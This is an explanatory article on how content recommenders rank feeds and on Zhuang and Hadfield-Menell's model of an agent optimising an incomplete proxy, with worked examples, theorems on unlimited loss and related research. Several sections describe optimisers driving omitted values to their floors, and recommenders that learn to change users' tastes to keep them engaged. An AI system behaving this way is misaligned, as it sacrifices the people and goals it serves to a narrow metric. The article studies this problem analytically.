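# A content recommender's objective as a sum of attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being

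## What is a content recommender, and in what sense does it have an objective?

A content recommender is software that picks a few items for each user from a very large stock of posts, videos, songs or articles, and puts them in order. Recommenders produce the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and TikTok's For You page. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, while social media companies mostly waited until the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The order matters because few people reach the end of a feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

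People who build or criticise recommenders usually describe them as optimising something, such as clicks, watch time or revenue. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this description into a small mathematical model. In the model, the designer cares about a platform's ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but gives the recommender an objective that includes only the first two. Whether this fits a real platform depends partly on what "objective" can mean for a system that is internally a chain of sorting steps.

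### One feed request

For example, X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code of its For You feed. X (2026) describes the stages in the notes to its May release. They follow the general pattern that Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blog posts, research papers, journalism and leaked documents.

On most platforms, before anyone opens the app, automated moderation removes items that break the law or the platform's rules, and it removes them for everybody. When a user opens the feed, the system loads that user's recent likes, replies and shares and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts, and others come from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the second kind, one model represents the user as a long list of numbers, another does the same for every post,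 and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This step has to be quick and can be crude, because it only needs to cut an enormous stock of posts down to a manageable pool. Thorburn and colleagues put the usual pool at about 500 items. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, puts X's pool at a few thousand. Simple filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts and anything the user has already seen.

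Next, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it and so on. X's notes list fifteen such actions, including muting the author and reporting the post. The model learned to make these estimates from past behaviour, and in effect it predicts from how similar users treated similar posts. Individuals are still hard to predict. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

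Engagement is what users do with content, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting and sharing. It dominates ranking largely because it arrives so quickly. A company may want revenue, contented users or a healthier public conversation, but those goals don't specify which post to show one person at a given moment, and nobody can trace the effect of that one choice on the goals. Engagement provides feedback on every post. The Knight essay therefore treats it as a stand-in for the higher goals, and adds that developers know its limits.

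The system then boils the predictions down to one number per post, the ranking score. The major platforms that have disclosed their methods mostly use a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. On X, muting, blocking and reporting have negative weights, so a post the user would probably report ranks lower.

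Sorting by this score alone can produce a monotonous feed, because the system scores each post separately. If one political story provokes outrage, posts about it can fill all the top places. A further step therefore adjusts the order. X, for instance, lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. The system then takes the top posts and does a final check for deleted posts, spam and gore. In the August code, X selects 50 posts and shows 35, which leaves extras to replace any that the final check removes.

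A separate recommender chooses the ads, and the feed software inserts them between the posts as the last step. X may reorder ordinary posts at this stage to avoid placing ads beside unsuitable content. None of the fifteen predictions in X's notes concerns advertising. A feed contributes to ad revenue indirectly, by keeping people there to see the ads.

### Weights, attributes and the proxy

An example with invented numbers shows what a weight does. A platform has two videos to offer one user, a woodworking lesson and a filmed quarrel, and for each video it predicts two actions, liking and commenting.

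| Video | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if a comment has weight 1 | Score if a comment has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking lesson | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Filmed quarrel | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

A like has weight 1 throughout. When a comment also has weight 1, the lesson ranks first. When a comment has weight 5, the quarrel ranks first, with a score of 0.10 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.40 against 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30 for the lesson. The two tie at a weight of 2.5. The videos, the user and the predictions are the same in both columns, so the order changes only because somebody at the company decided that a comment should count for more.

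Likes and comments still differ greatly from what the designer ultimately cares about. An attribute is a feature of the platform's overall state that the designer values, such as content diversity. True utility is the designer's full valuation of that state, which in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is the sum of the four attributes. The proxy is the objective that the recommender actually receives. It depends on only some of these attributes, which are called proxy attributes, and the rest are called omitted attributes.

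Suppose a million people see the quarrel and it makes commenters nastier to one another. Community well-being falls, and so does true utility. The quarrel's score stays at 0.40 unless the nastiness changes how likely people are to like or comment. If it does, the score could rise, since an angry viewer may well comment more.

True utility in the model and the ranking score on a platform are easy to confuse because both are sums. The ranking score adds up predicted actions by one user on one item, while true utility adds up attributes of the entire platform. A like is at best evidence about an attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly let watch time or clicks represent ad revenue.

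### Where the pursuit of the objective happens

In the model, the recommender is an agent that changes the state of the world in pursuit of an objective. Its recommendations can change how much people watch, for example. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users and estimated how much they would have watched under other systems. Recommending the most popular titles would have cut engagement by 12%, and recommending at random would have cut it by 16%. The researchers, most of whom worked at Netflix, regard these effects as economically large. The figures also imply that most viewing would continue with a random homepage, although the comparison includes titles that people searched for and keeps the "continue watching" row in place.

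The part of a recommender that pursues an objective is harder to identify. The prediction model does not pursue one, because its training rewards accuracy, and correctly predicting that the user will scroll past is as good as correctly predicting a click. The scoring formula comes closer, because the software shows whatever scores highest, but it scores one item at a time and counts only the user's reaction to that item. X even blocks its model from comparing candidates with each other, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the pool. No part of this system plans for what the user's habits will be months later.

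Over months, though, the process around the model does push it in a particular direction. One part of this process is retraining, in which data on how people respond to the feed is used to train the next version of the model. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes rich-get-richer effects, in which small early differences grow, to this loop between the feed and people's behaviour. Another part is A/B testing, in which the company gives a new version of the feed to a random group of users and compares them with a control group on the old version, using a metric such as time spent. Companies tend to give everyone the versions that raise the metric. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, in *What are you optimizing for?*, list this launch decision as one of three common points at which designers steer a recommender towards a goal, alongside the training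 objective and direct changes to what the system serves. According to Thorburn and colleagues, some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, also let an algorithm choose the weights to maximise one overriding metric, such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Companies also reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, according to *Better Feeds*, an expert report on recommender design by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025).

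If a company launches thirty changes in a year and each raises watch time by 0.2%, together they raise it by about 6%. No person or program has to plan that total. A change that raised watch time but made the comment threads nastier would pass the same test if nobody was measuring the threads.

The model needs no more agency than this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat their agent as a black box that increases the proxy's value in small steps, and they assume nothing about how it finds those steps. The whole cycle of retraining, testing and launching fits that description much better than a single ranking model does, though still imperfectly, because the cycle includes people who can anticipate problems and change the objective. Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform optimises for engagement alone; scores may also include penalties for probable ad farms or low-quality news.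 But Stray and colleagues found that designers make such repairs one problem at a time, often after the problem has become widespread. A fixed proxy therefore seems to describe a platform fairly well between repairs, but poorly over its whole history.

### Recommenders that plan

A recommender can also be an agent in a stronger sense if it is trained with reinforcement learning to choose actions that maximize the total reward over a sequence. If the reward counts every visit over three months, the system may learn to show a slightly duller video today because people who watch it return more often. It may also learn to show videos that change users in ways that make them easier to keep on the platform.

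*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, as when a recommender alters its users' tastes or drives some of them away. Machine-learning methods commonly assume that their data come from a fixed source that they don't influence. In a toy simulation of content recommendation, strong versions of meta-learning, an outer loop that tunes the learning process itself, improved performance by changing the users. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also failed some of the paper's tests for this kind of incentive. Both methods passed with a countermeasure, which suggests that the incentive depends on how a system learns as well as on its objective.

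Rounds of A/B tests are also an outer loop, so a platform might acquire some of the same tendency without using reinforcement learning. This is only an analogy, since Krueger and colleagues worked with toy environments. How far it applies probably depends on the length of the tests, because a two-week experiment can select only for effects that appear within two weeks. Moehring and colleagues want companies to exempt some users from design changes for at least twelve months to measure slow effects. A company that based its launches on such results would in effect be running an agent with a longer horizon. Whether users benefited would depend on the metric.

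### On whose behalf

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the two have different aims, as when a company pays its salesmen per order and they sell products that customers return a week later. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the designer is the principal and the recommender is the agent. A conflict arises whenever the recommender's objective leaves out part of what the designer values, even if the recommender has no interests of its own.

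Under this definition, the principal can be a user, a system designer or a company. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the choice affects whether a platform's recommender counts as misaligned. If the principal is a company that cares only about ad revenue, a recommender that maximises ad revenue is aligned, however badly the community fares. Any public objection is then to the company's goals. The four-attribute example instead assumes that the designer values community well-being but has not managed to put it into the objective.

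Companies and users have partly different interests, even when nobody has been careless. Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute argue that ad-funded platforms can't raise prices for users, so they have a strong incentive to raise what advertisers will pay. They add that weak competition lets these platforms neglect the user's experience. A subscription may narrow the gap between the two interests without closing it. Zielnicki and colleagues treat engagement and diversity of viewing on Netflix as strong proxies for value to the firm, because both correlate with satisfaction and retention, but they decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to viewers.

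The public is wider still, since it includes people who never open the app. Stray and colleagues mention driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, and product recommendations with environmental costs. Users also care about more than their own feeds. Someone who flags a post as misinformation has already seen it, so the flag mainly helps other people.

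## How does the four-attribute model work?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the recommender to illustrate a more general model of a designer and an AI agent. They represent the state of the world as a list, s, of L numbers, one for each attribute. A platform with four attributes might be in the state (1, 1, 7, 7). A higher number always means more of something good, so a harm such as harassment has to be measured in reverse, as freedom from harassment.

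True utility, U(s), combines the four attributes into one number. It must be continuous, so a tiny change in the state never makes it jump, and it must rise whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A designer who thinks a platform can have too much diversity would have to redefine that attribute to use the model.

A resource constraint prevents the agent from raising every attribute forever. A function C(s) measures how far a state is over or under budget, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. C rises with every attribute, so every improvement uses up some of the resource. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, suggests thinking of the resource as money. Once the budget runs out, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

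Each attribute also has a lower bound, or floor, which determines how much damage the agent can do. Hadfield-Menell (2021), who retells the example in the doctoral thesis *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the floors as limits that the environment imposes. For instance, if a platform became unpleasant enough, its users might change their behaviour or society might regulate it.

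### The designer and the agent

The designer can influence the state only through the agent, by choosing which attributes go into the proxy and how the proxy combines them. The number of proxy attributes, J, must be smaller than the total, L, so the proxy always omits at least one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell justify this by arguing that limits on engineering and human thought prevent anyone from giving a machine a complete list of what they care about.

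The agent then changes the attributes little by little. A rate function, f(t), gives the speed and direction in which each attribute is moving at time t. Adding up all the changes so far gives the current state:

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du

If diversity starts at 7 and falls by 0.5 a week, it is at 5 after four weeks. The agent may pass only through feasible states, so it can't exceed the resource limit now and make up for it later. The proxy may dip along the way, but in the long run it must approach the highest value that any feasible state offers, or grow without bound if there is no highest value.

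### The recommender example

With A for ad revenue, B for engagement quality, C for content diversity and D for community well-being, true utility and the constraint are:

U = A + B + C + D

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The paper writes the second line as C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C(s) is the sum of squares minus 100. The C does not stand for diversity.

The limit of 100 represents users' finite attention and the interface's finite space. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no particular reason for using squares, but squaring usefully makes each extra unit of an attribute use more of this budget than the one before. Raising diversity from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget (4 − 1), while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15 (64 − 49). Similarly, the first unfamiliar post in a feed might replace something the user would hardly have missed, while the tenth might replace something they would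 have enjoyed.

Each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last, which favours a balance across attributes. When all four attributes count equally towards utility and draw on the budget in the same way, the best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), which uses the whole budget and gives a true utility of 20.

The example doesn't specify floors (minimum values) for the attributes. Zero is the natural choice, because the sum of squares can represent resource use only when attributes are at or above zero. Below zero, improving an attribute from −5 to −4 would reduce the sum and so free up resources, which contradicts the assumption that every improvement uses resources.

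The model starts with a feed in chronological or random order. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that such a feed has high diversity and high community well-being, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### Why revenue and engagement quality?

The designers in the example choose their proxy based on what they can measure. Ad revenue is easy to measure. Engagement quality and diversity are harder and cost money to measure, and community well-being is extremely difficult. In Hadfield-Menell's retelling, the designers put their engineering effort into measuring, and therefore optimising, revenue and engagement quality.

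This explains why the proxy includes revenue and excludes well-being, but not why it includes engagement quality rather than diversity, since the paper rates those two as equally troublesome. Commercial interest might decide between them on a real platform, but the example gives no reason for the choice.

The designers in the example know all four attributes but leave two out because they have no good way to turn them into numbers. This also differs slightly from the general model, where the designer can't list everything that matters.

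Hadfield-Menell connects this problem to work by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom on jobs that combine several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays a teacher according to pupils' test scores, the teacher has a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore serve the school better than a bonus, even though test scores are easy to measure and worth something. For a recommender, the equivalent would be to optimise revenue less aggressively than the data allow.

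Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a simulation of the example in two panels. The first shows proxy utility and true utility as the agent optimises revenue and engagement quality. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, while the gap between the two curves widens. The second panel shows true utility for every pair of proxy attributes. Optimising any of these pairs eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

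### One feed, step by step

The same pattern appears in a small calculation, which is not from the paper and uses invented starting numbers. Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), low in revenue and engagement quality and high in diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, so the feed has no spare resources. True utility is 16 and the proxy, A + B, is 2.

Now let revenue and engagement quality rise together, while diversity and well-being fall together by just enough to stay within the limit.

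| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early trades gain more than they lose. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget, enough to raise revenue from 1 to 3.74, so the platform gives up one point of diversity for 2.74 points of revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5), a small trade gains about as much as it loses. By (7, 7, 1, 1), a trade loses far more than it gains. Giving up the last point of diversity frees one unit of the budget, which raises revenue from 7 to only 7.07.

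The agent makes that trade anyway because its objective counts the 0.07 and has no term for diversity. Everything after (5, 5, 5, 5) is overoptimisation, in which the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls. From that point to the end, the proxy rises 41% and true utility falls 29%.

When the proxy reaches 14, or 99% of its maximum, the platform is exactly as good as it was at the start, so the whole net loss comes in the last 1%. An agent that stopped at 95% would leave the designer better off than the original feed did, though worse off than at the peak. This pattern probably reflects the squared constraint more than real platforms, but it shows that the result of optimising a proxy fully can be a poor guide to the result of optimising it moderately. In practice, the designer can't tell from the proxy's value where the peak is.

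The table shows one of many possible routes, since the agent can change the attributes in any order. It could reduce diversity to zero before changing well-being, and true utility would then follow a different curve. Every route must eventually lead to the same point, (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), because the sum of revenue and engagement quality has its highest feasible value only there.

### Other proxies

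When the floor is zero, the final state can be calculated for any number J of equally weighted proxy attributes. The agent puts none of its budget of 100 into the omitted attributes, because they add nothing to its score. It divides the budget equally among the proxy attributes, because raising the lowest one by a further unit always takes the least budget. Each proxy attribute therefore gets 100/J and ends at √(100/J), or 10/√J. Together, the J attributes give a final true utility of 10√J.

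| Number of proxy attributes | Value of each at the end | Final true utility | Change from a start of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.14 | −1.86 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 17.32 | +1.32 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | +4 |

Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), optimizing a proxy with any two attributes ends in a loss, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second panel. A proxy with any three attributes ends in a small gain over the starting state, although the omitted attribute still drops to zero and the result is 2.68 worse for the designer than the best feasible state. An incomplete proxy therefore does not always do net harm in this version of the example. The paper's theorems reach their harsher conclusion by allowing the attributes' minimum values to be low enough for a net loss.

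The final total is the same whichever two attributes form the pair, but the path to it depends heavily on the choice. Suppose a designer worried about the community gives the agent diversity and well-being. True utility then falls steadily from 16 to 14.14. Both attributes already stand at 7, where further units take a lot of resources, and the agent gets those resources from revenue and engagement quality, each of which has only one point left to lose. With a mixed pair such as revenue and diversity, true utility can rise first. The agent might begin by shifting resources from diversity to revenue until both stand at 5, which takes the state to (5, 1, 5, 7) and true utility to 18. After that, it can increase the proxy only by taking from engagement quality and well-being.

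In this model, an attribute's importance to the designer doesn't determine whether it belongs in the proxy. All four attributes matter equally, but a proxy made of ad revenue and engagement quality does far more good during optimization than one made of diversity and community well-being, simply because the first two start out neglected.

### Other starting points

The feed at (1, 1, 7, 7) is also fairly good to begin with. Its true utility is 16, or 80% of the maximum, so the agent can reduce it a lot. When the proxy has two attributes, true utility ends up lower if it starts above 14.14 and higher if it starts below that.

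A feed at (2, 2, 4, 4) still has more diversity and well-being than revenue or engagement quality. Its true utility is 12, and its squares add up to 40, which leaves 60 units of the budget unused. If the agent optimises revenue and engagement quality, true utility ends at 14.14 as before, but this time that is a gain of 2.14.

In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell explains the difference by describing two phases of optimisation. At first the world is relatively unoptimised and the agent can put unused resources into things the designer cares about, so almost any reasonable objective helps. Once the agent reaches the resource limit, it starts taking resources from the attributes left out of its objective. Because returns diminish, these transfers eventually lose more value than they add.

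Starting from (2, 2, 4, 4), an agent that spends the idle resources first can raise revenue and engagement quality to 5.83 each while leaving diversity and well-being at 4. True utility reaches 19.66, almost the maximum, before the second phase lowers it to 14.14. A designer who compared only the first and last states would record an improvement of 2.14 and miss the fall of 5.52 caused by overoptimisation.

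The same proxy can also produce a gain when no resources are idle. For example, it would improve the state (1, 1, 1, 9.85), which is on the limit but has nearly everything in well-being and adds up to just 12.85.

Neth makes the point about starting states with a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. True utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can go below zero, and the proxy is x alone. Optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so true utility is about 4.25. That is a clear loss from (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but a slight gain from (2, 2), where it is 4. Neth attributes the gain to the floor, which limits the loss in y to two points. In both examples, whether optimising the proxy does harm depends on the starting state and the floors.

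### What the model leaves out

In the model, the agent measures ad revenue and engagement quality without error. On a real platform, signals such as clicks can rise while the attribute behind them stays flat or falls, as when people click on a misleading headline and regret it. Neth calls the paper's kind of proxy a subset proxy, because it contains some of the true attributes and nothing else, and contrasts it with a correlated proxy, which measures something different that tends to move with what the designer wants. Most real engagement metrics are correlated proxies. One advantage of leaving out measurement error is that all the harm in the example comes from the missing attributes, so better measurement of revenue and engagement quality would not prevent any of it.

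The model also doesn't represent individual users, since each attribute is one number for the whole platform. A diversity of 7 could mean that everybody sees a moderately varied feed, or that half the users see an extremely varied one and the other half see the same thing every day. Each person's well-being could be a separate attribute, but the designer would then have to decide how much one person must gain to make up for another's loss. Neth notes that the true utility function presupposes that such comparisons between people are already settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to later work.

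The model also leaves out uncertainty about what the designer wants. In the example, a point of well-being is always worth exactly as much as a point of ad revenue. Real designers may not know how much of one they would trade for the other, may disagree with colleagues about it, or may change their minds once they see the results. One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, doubted that a fixed list of numbers leading to a single value could represent human preferences at all. The reviewer argued that for broad tasks, people have several objectives at once and can rank only some of the outcomes.

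Another reviewer complained that the paper didn't explain how heavily it relied on the assumption that utility and cost increase with every attribute. The complaint seems fair. Every attribute uses the shared resource, so cutting any omitted attribute frees some of it for the agent to use on the proxy. If maintaining well-being used none of the resource, an agent that ignored well-being would have no reason to reduce it. In the podcast, Hadfield-Menell defends the assumptions as similar to those that economists usually make about utility, but adds, "I won't argue that it's necessarily true."

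Hadfield-Menell notes that the model doesn't represent the dynamics of the world, so the state changes only when the agent changes it. Users don't get bored, no rival app appears, and community well-being that had fallen to zero could return to 7 as soon as the agent gave it the resources. The budget stays fixed at 100. On a real platform, falling well-being might drive people away and shrink the total attention available, which would eventually reduce ad revenue and so affect the proxy.

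The model considers only proxies that omit at least one attribute. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In the recommender example, a proxy that counts revenue and engagement quality seven times as heavily as the other two attributes settles at (7, 7, 1, 1), where true utility is 16, no better than the starting feed. Cross and colleagues also prove that for any feasible state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that increases in every attribute has its maximum there. One such state is (10, 0, 0, 0), all revenue, with a true utility of 10. A proxy that includes every attribute can therefore lead to a worse platform than one that omits two. The theorem establishes only that such proxies exist, and the researchers do not estimate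 how often a designer or a training process would arrive at one.

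## Why does leaving an attribute out do harm, and when is the harm unlimited?

In the feed that started at (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being both ended at zero, although the designer valued them as much as revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this generally happens to omitted attributes when an agent fully optimises an incomplete proxy. They also give conditions under which the resulting loss is unlimited. The recommender example, as printed, does not meet those conditions, but it would with a different constraint.

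### Omitted attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises whenever one of its attributes rises. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state.

Suppose the agent has settled on a state where well-being is still slightly above its floor. Every attribute uses some of the resource, so the agent could lower well-being a little and use the freed resource to raise ad revenue, which would increase the proxy. This contradicts the model's assumption that the agent reaches the highest feasible value of the proxy.

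This argument doesn't use the designer's true utility, so the agent would drive well-being to its minimum even if the designer valued a point of well-being a thousand times as much as a point of revenue.

An attribute can fall to its floor without lowering true utility overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may even be optimal, and in the recommender example a proxy with three attributes improves on the starting feed although the fourth falls to zero. Theorem 1 also doesn't cover an agent that never settles because its proxy can keep rising. Both gaps lead to the second theorem, which concerns true utility directly.

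### When the loss has no limit

Optimisation is "u-costly" if an agent that fully optimises the proxy is certain to bring true utility down to u or lower, where u is a level the designer would consider terrible, say −50.

Theorem 2's condition is that, for every u, the set of feasible states with a true utility of at least u is compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it infeasible or give it a true utility below u. If the condition holds, every incomplete proxy can be u-costly for every u, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The converse is also true.

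The proof resembles the previous one. A continuous function has a maximum on a compact set, so among the feasible states no worse than −50, one has the highest proxy value. From there, the agent can cut an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to increase a proxy attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any state no worse than −50, so it must be worse than −50. An agent that optimises fully will eventually pass the old maximum, and every state it reaches after that will be worse than −50. The floor matters only because it must be low enough to allow the cut.

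For the converse, suppose the set is not compact for some level of utility. Then there is an endless series of feasible states, all at least that good, along which some attribute rises or falls without limit. If revenue rises without limit, the designer can use revenue alone as the proxy. The agent can then follow the series, raising the proxy forever while true utility keeps returning to the acceptable level. If an attribute falls without limit, a suitable proxy made of all the others has the same effect. Serious harm may still happen, but it is no longer guaranteed.

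If the constraint were A + B + C + D ≤ 20, the agent could always trade one point of any attribute for one point of another. It could raise revenue by a million points and lower well-being by a million without changing true utility. Leaving out an attribute does unlimited harm only if the exchange rate gets worse as the agent continues trading.

In Theorem 2 the floor depends on u, so the harm can still be limited on a given platform. If the platform's floors are fixed, true utility can't fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. The theorem guarantees that lower floors allow ever larger losses, and that the loss has no limit if an omitted attribute has no floor.

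### Sensitivity

To find out which worlds meet the compactness condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The first term is the rate at which true utility rises with the attribute, and the second is the rate at which the attribute uses up the budget. Their ratio is how much true utility would rise if the agent used one more unit of budget on this attribute now.

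In the recommender example, each point of an attribute adds 1 to true utility. An attribute at level s uses s² units of budget, which rises at a rate of 2s, so its sensitivity, the utility gained per extra unit of budget, is 1/(2s). At (1, 1, 7, 7), sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so moving a small amount of budget from diversity to revenue adds seven times as much utility as it removes. At (5, 5, 5, 5), every attribute has a sensitivity of 0.1. At (7, 7, 1, 1), sensitivity is about 0.07 for revenue and 0.5 for diversity.

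Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

- An attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero.
- True utility and the constraint function are both sums with a separate term for each attribute.
- Every extra point of an attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of the budget, however low the attribute already is.

The proof follows a straight line away from the starting state. At least one attribute must fall along the line, because otherwise the world would soon exceed its budget. As the rising attributes increase, each further unit of budget put into them eventually adds almost no true utility. Taking a unit from a falling attribute reduces true utility by at least as much as it would have at the start. Beyond some point, every unit transferred therefore lowers true utility by at least a fixed amount. Under the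 third condition, going further along the line always transfers more budget, so the losses add up without limit.

### Does the recommender example qualify?

In the caption to their plot of every pair of proxy attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the eventual losses occur because the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. A check that is not in the paper shows that the example meets only some of them.

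The feasible states form a ball of radius 10 around zero, so they are bounded and the compactness condition holds. But the theorem also assumes that every improvement uses some of the budget, which fails for negative values when the budget is a sum of squares. Cutting diversity from zero to −1 would free no budget. The agent therefore stops at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a true utility of 14.14, whether the floor is 0, −5 or −1,000.

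If Theorem 2 applied, some floor would be low enough to bring true utility down to −50. But the worst feasible state, (−5, −5, −5, −5), has a true utility of −20, and an agent optimising revenue and engagement quality would never reach it. Setting the floors at zero lets Theorem 1 apply, but it also rules out the lower floors that Theorem 2 requires.

The printed example therefore shows overoptimisation but not unlimited loss. The plot shows losses because the starting feed is better than 14.14. Theorem 2, by contrast, would guarantee a loss from any starting state if the floors were low enough.

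A different constraint repairs the example. This version is also not from the paper:

(A + eᴬ) + (B + eᴮ) + (C + eᶜ) + (D + eᴰ) ≤ 4

Here e is about 2.718. Every attribute starts at zero, which now stands for its present level, so a negative number means worse than today. The starting feed uses exactly 4 units of budget and is the best feasible feed, with a true utility of 0. An attribute's sensitivity is 1/(1 + eˢ), which is one half at the start, approaches zero as the attribute rises and approaches 1 as it falls. Every extra point uses more than 1 unit of budget. All three conditions of Proposition 1 hold.

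Suppose that the agent now cuts well-being and spends everything it frees on revenue, while engagement quality and diversity stay at zero.

| Well-being | Ad revenue | True utility | Well-being given up per extra point of revenue since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| −1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1.5 |
| −20 | 2.95 | −17.05 | 8.4 |
| −100 | 4.58 | −95.42 | 49 |
| −1,000 | 6.90 | −993.10 | 387 |

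Cutting well-being by 20 raises revenue by only 2.95 points, and each further cut adds less. The agent keeps cutting because each cut still raises its proxy. If it cuts both diversity and well-being to −20, revenue and engagement quality each rise to 2.95, and true utility falls to −34.1. The decline can stop only if there is a lower limit on diversity and well-being.

Proposition 1's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Without the plain A, B, C and D terms, the constraint would be eᴬ + eᴮ + eᶜ + eᴰ ≤ 4, and cutting an attribute that was already very low would free almost no room under it. The third condition would then fail, but Theorem 2 would still apply. If well-being alone fell without limit, revenue could rise by at most 0.69 points.

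### Harm on a platform with a floor

Community well-being on a real platform probably can't fall forever, because at some point the community leaves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) rules out unlimited loss by assuming that the designer's valuation of an outcome always lies between −1 and 1. It defines a catastrophe as an expected value below a chosen threshold. That threshold can't be higher than the value the designer could expect from an agent that knew nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, and its expected value can't fall below the threshold, so only a more competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

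They consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid, and they base their argument on information instead of a shared resource. To stay above the threshold, a very capable agent needs an objective that contains a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. This minimum grows as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, because the objective then has to rank a great many alternatives correctly. In their example of an agent that maintains software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

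This result assumes that the agent learns nothing about the value of other outcomes from the value of one, or nothing about those outside a known group of equally good outcomes. That assumption seems too strong for a feed, where slightly less diversity is usually slightly worse.

Cross and colleagues instead grade a proxy by the upper limit on true utility once optimisation is complete. In the original example, with floors at zero, the proxy made of revenue and engagement quality would get a grade of 14.14. They call a proxy "catastrophic" without qualification only if it drives true utility to its lowest possible value, which is 0 here, so the original example is far from catastrophic by that standard.

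Severe harm can also occur when attributes don't compete. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four switch settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy can match the designer's values on the other three settings but give the crash the highest score, so an agent that optimises it will crash the trains.

### The same problem with human workers

Economists and management scholars studied this trade-off in people long before anyone applied it to recommenders. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates a 1975 article whose many examples include an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims department by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid too little but rarely when it paid too much. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

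Kerr attributes many such failures to tasks with some parts that are easy to observe and others that are hard to observe, but also lists hypocrisy as a cause. Sometimes the person who sets the rewards wants the behaviour they get, whatever they say in public. The same could be true of a platform that says it values community well-being, and its recommender would then be less misaligned with the platform's actual goals than it looks.

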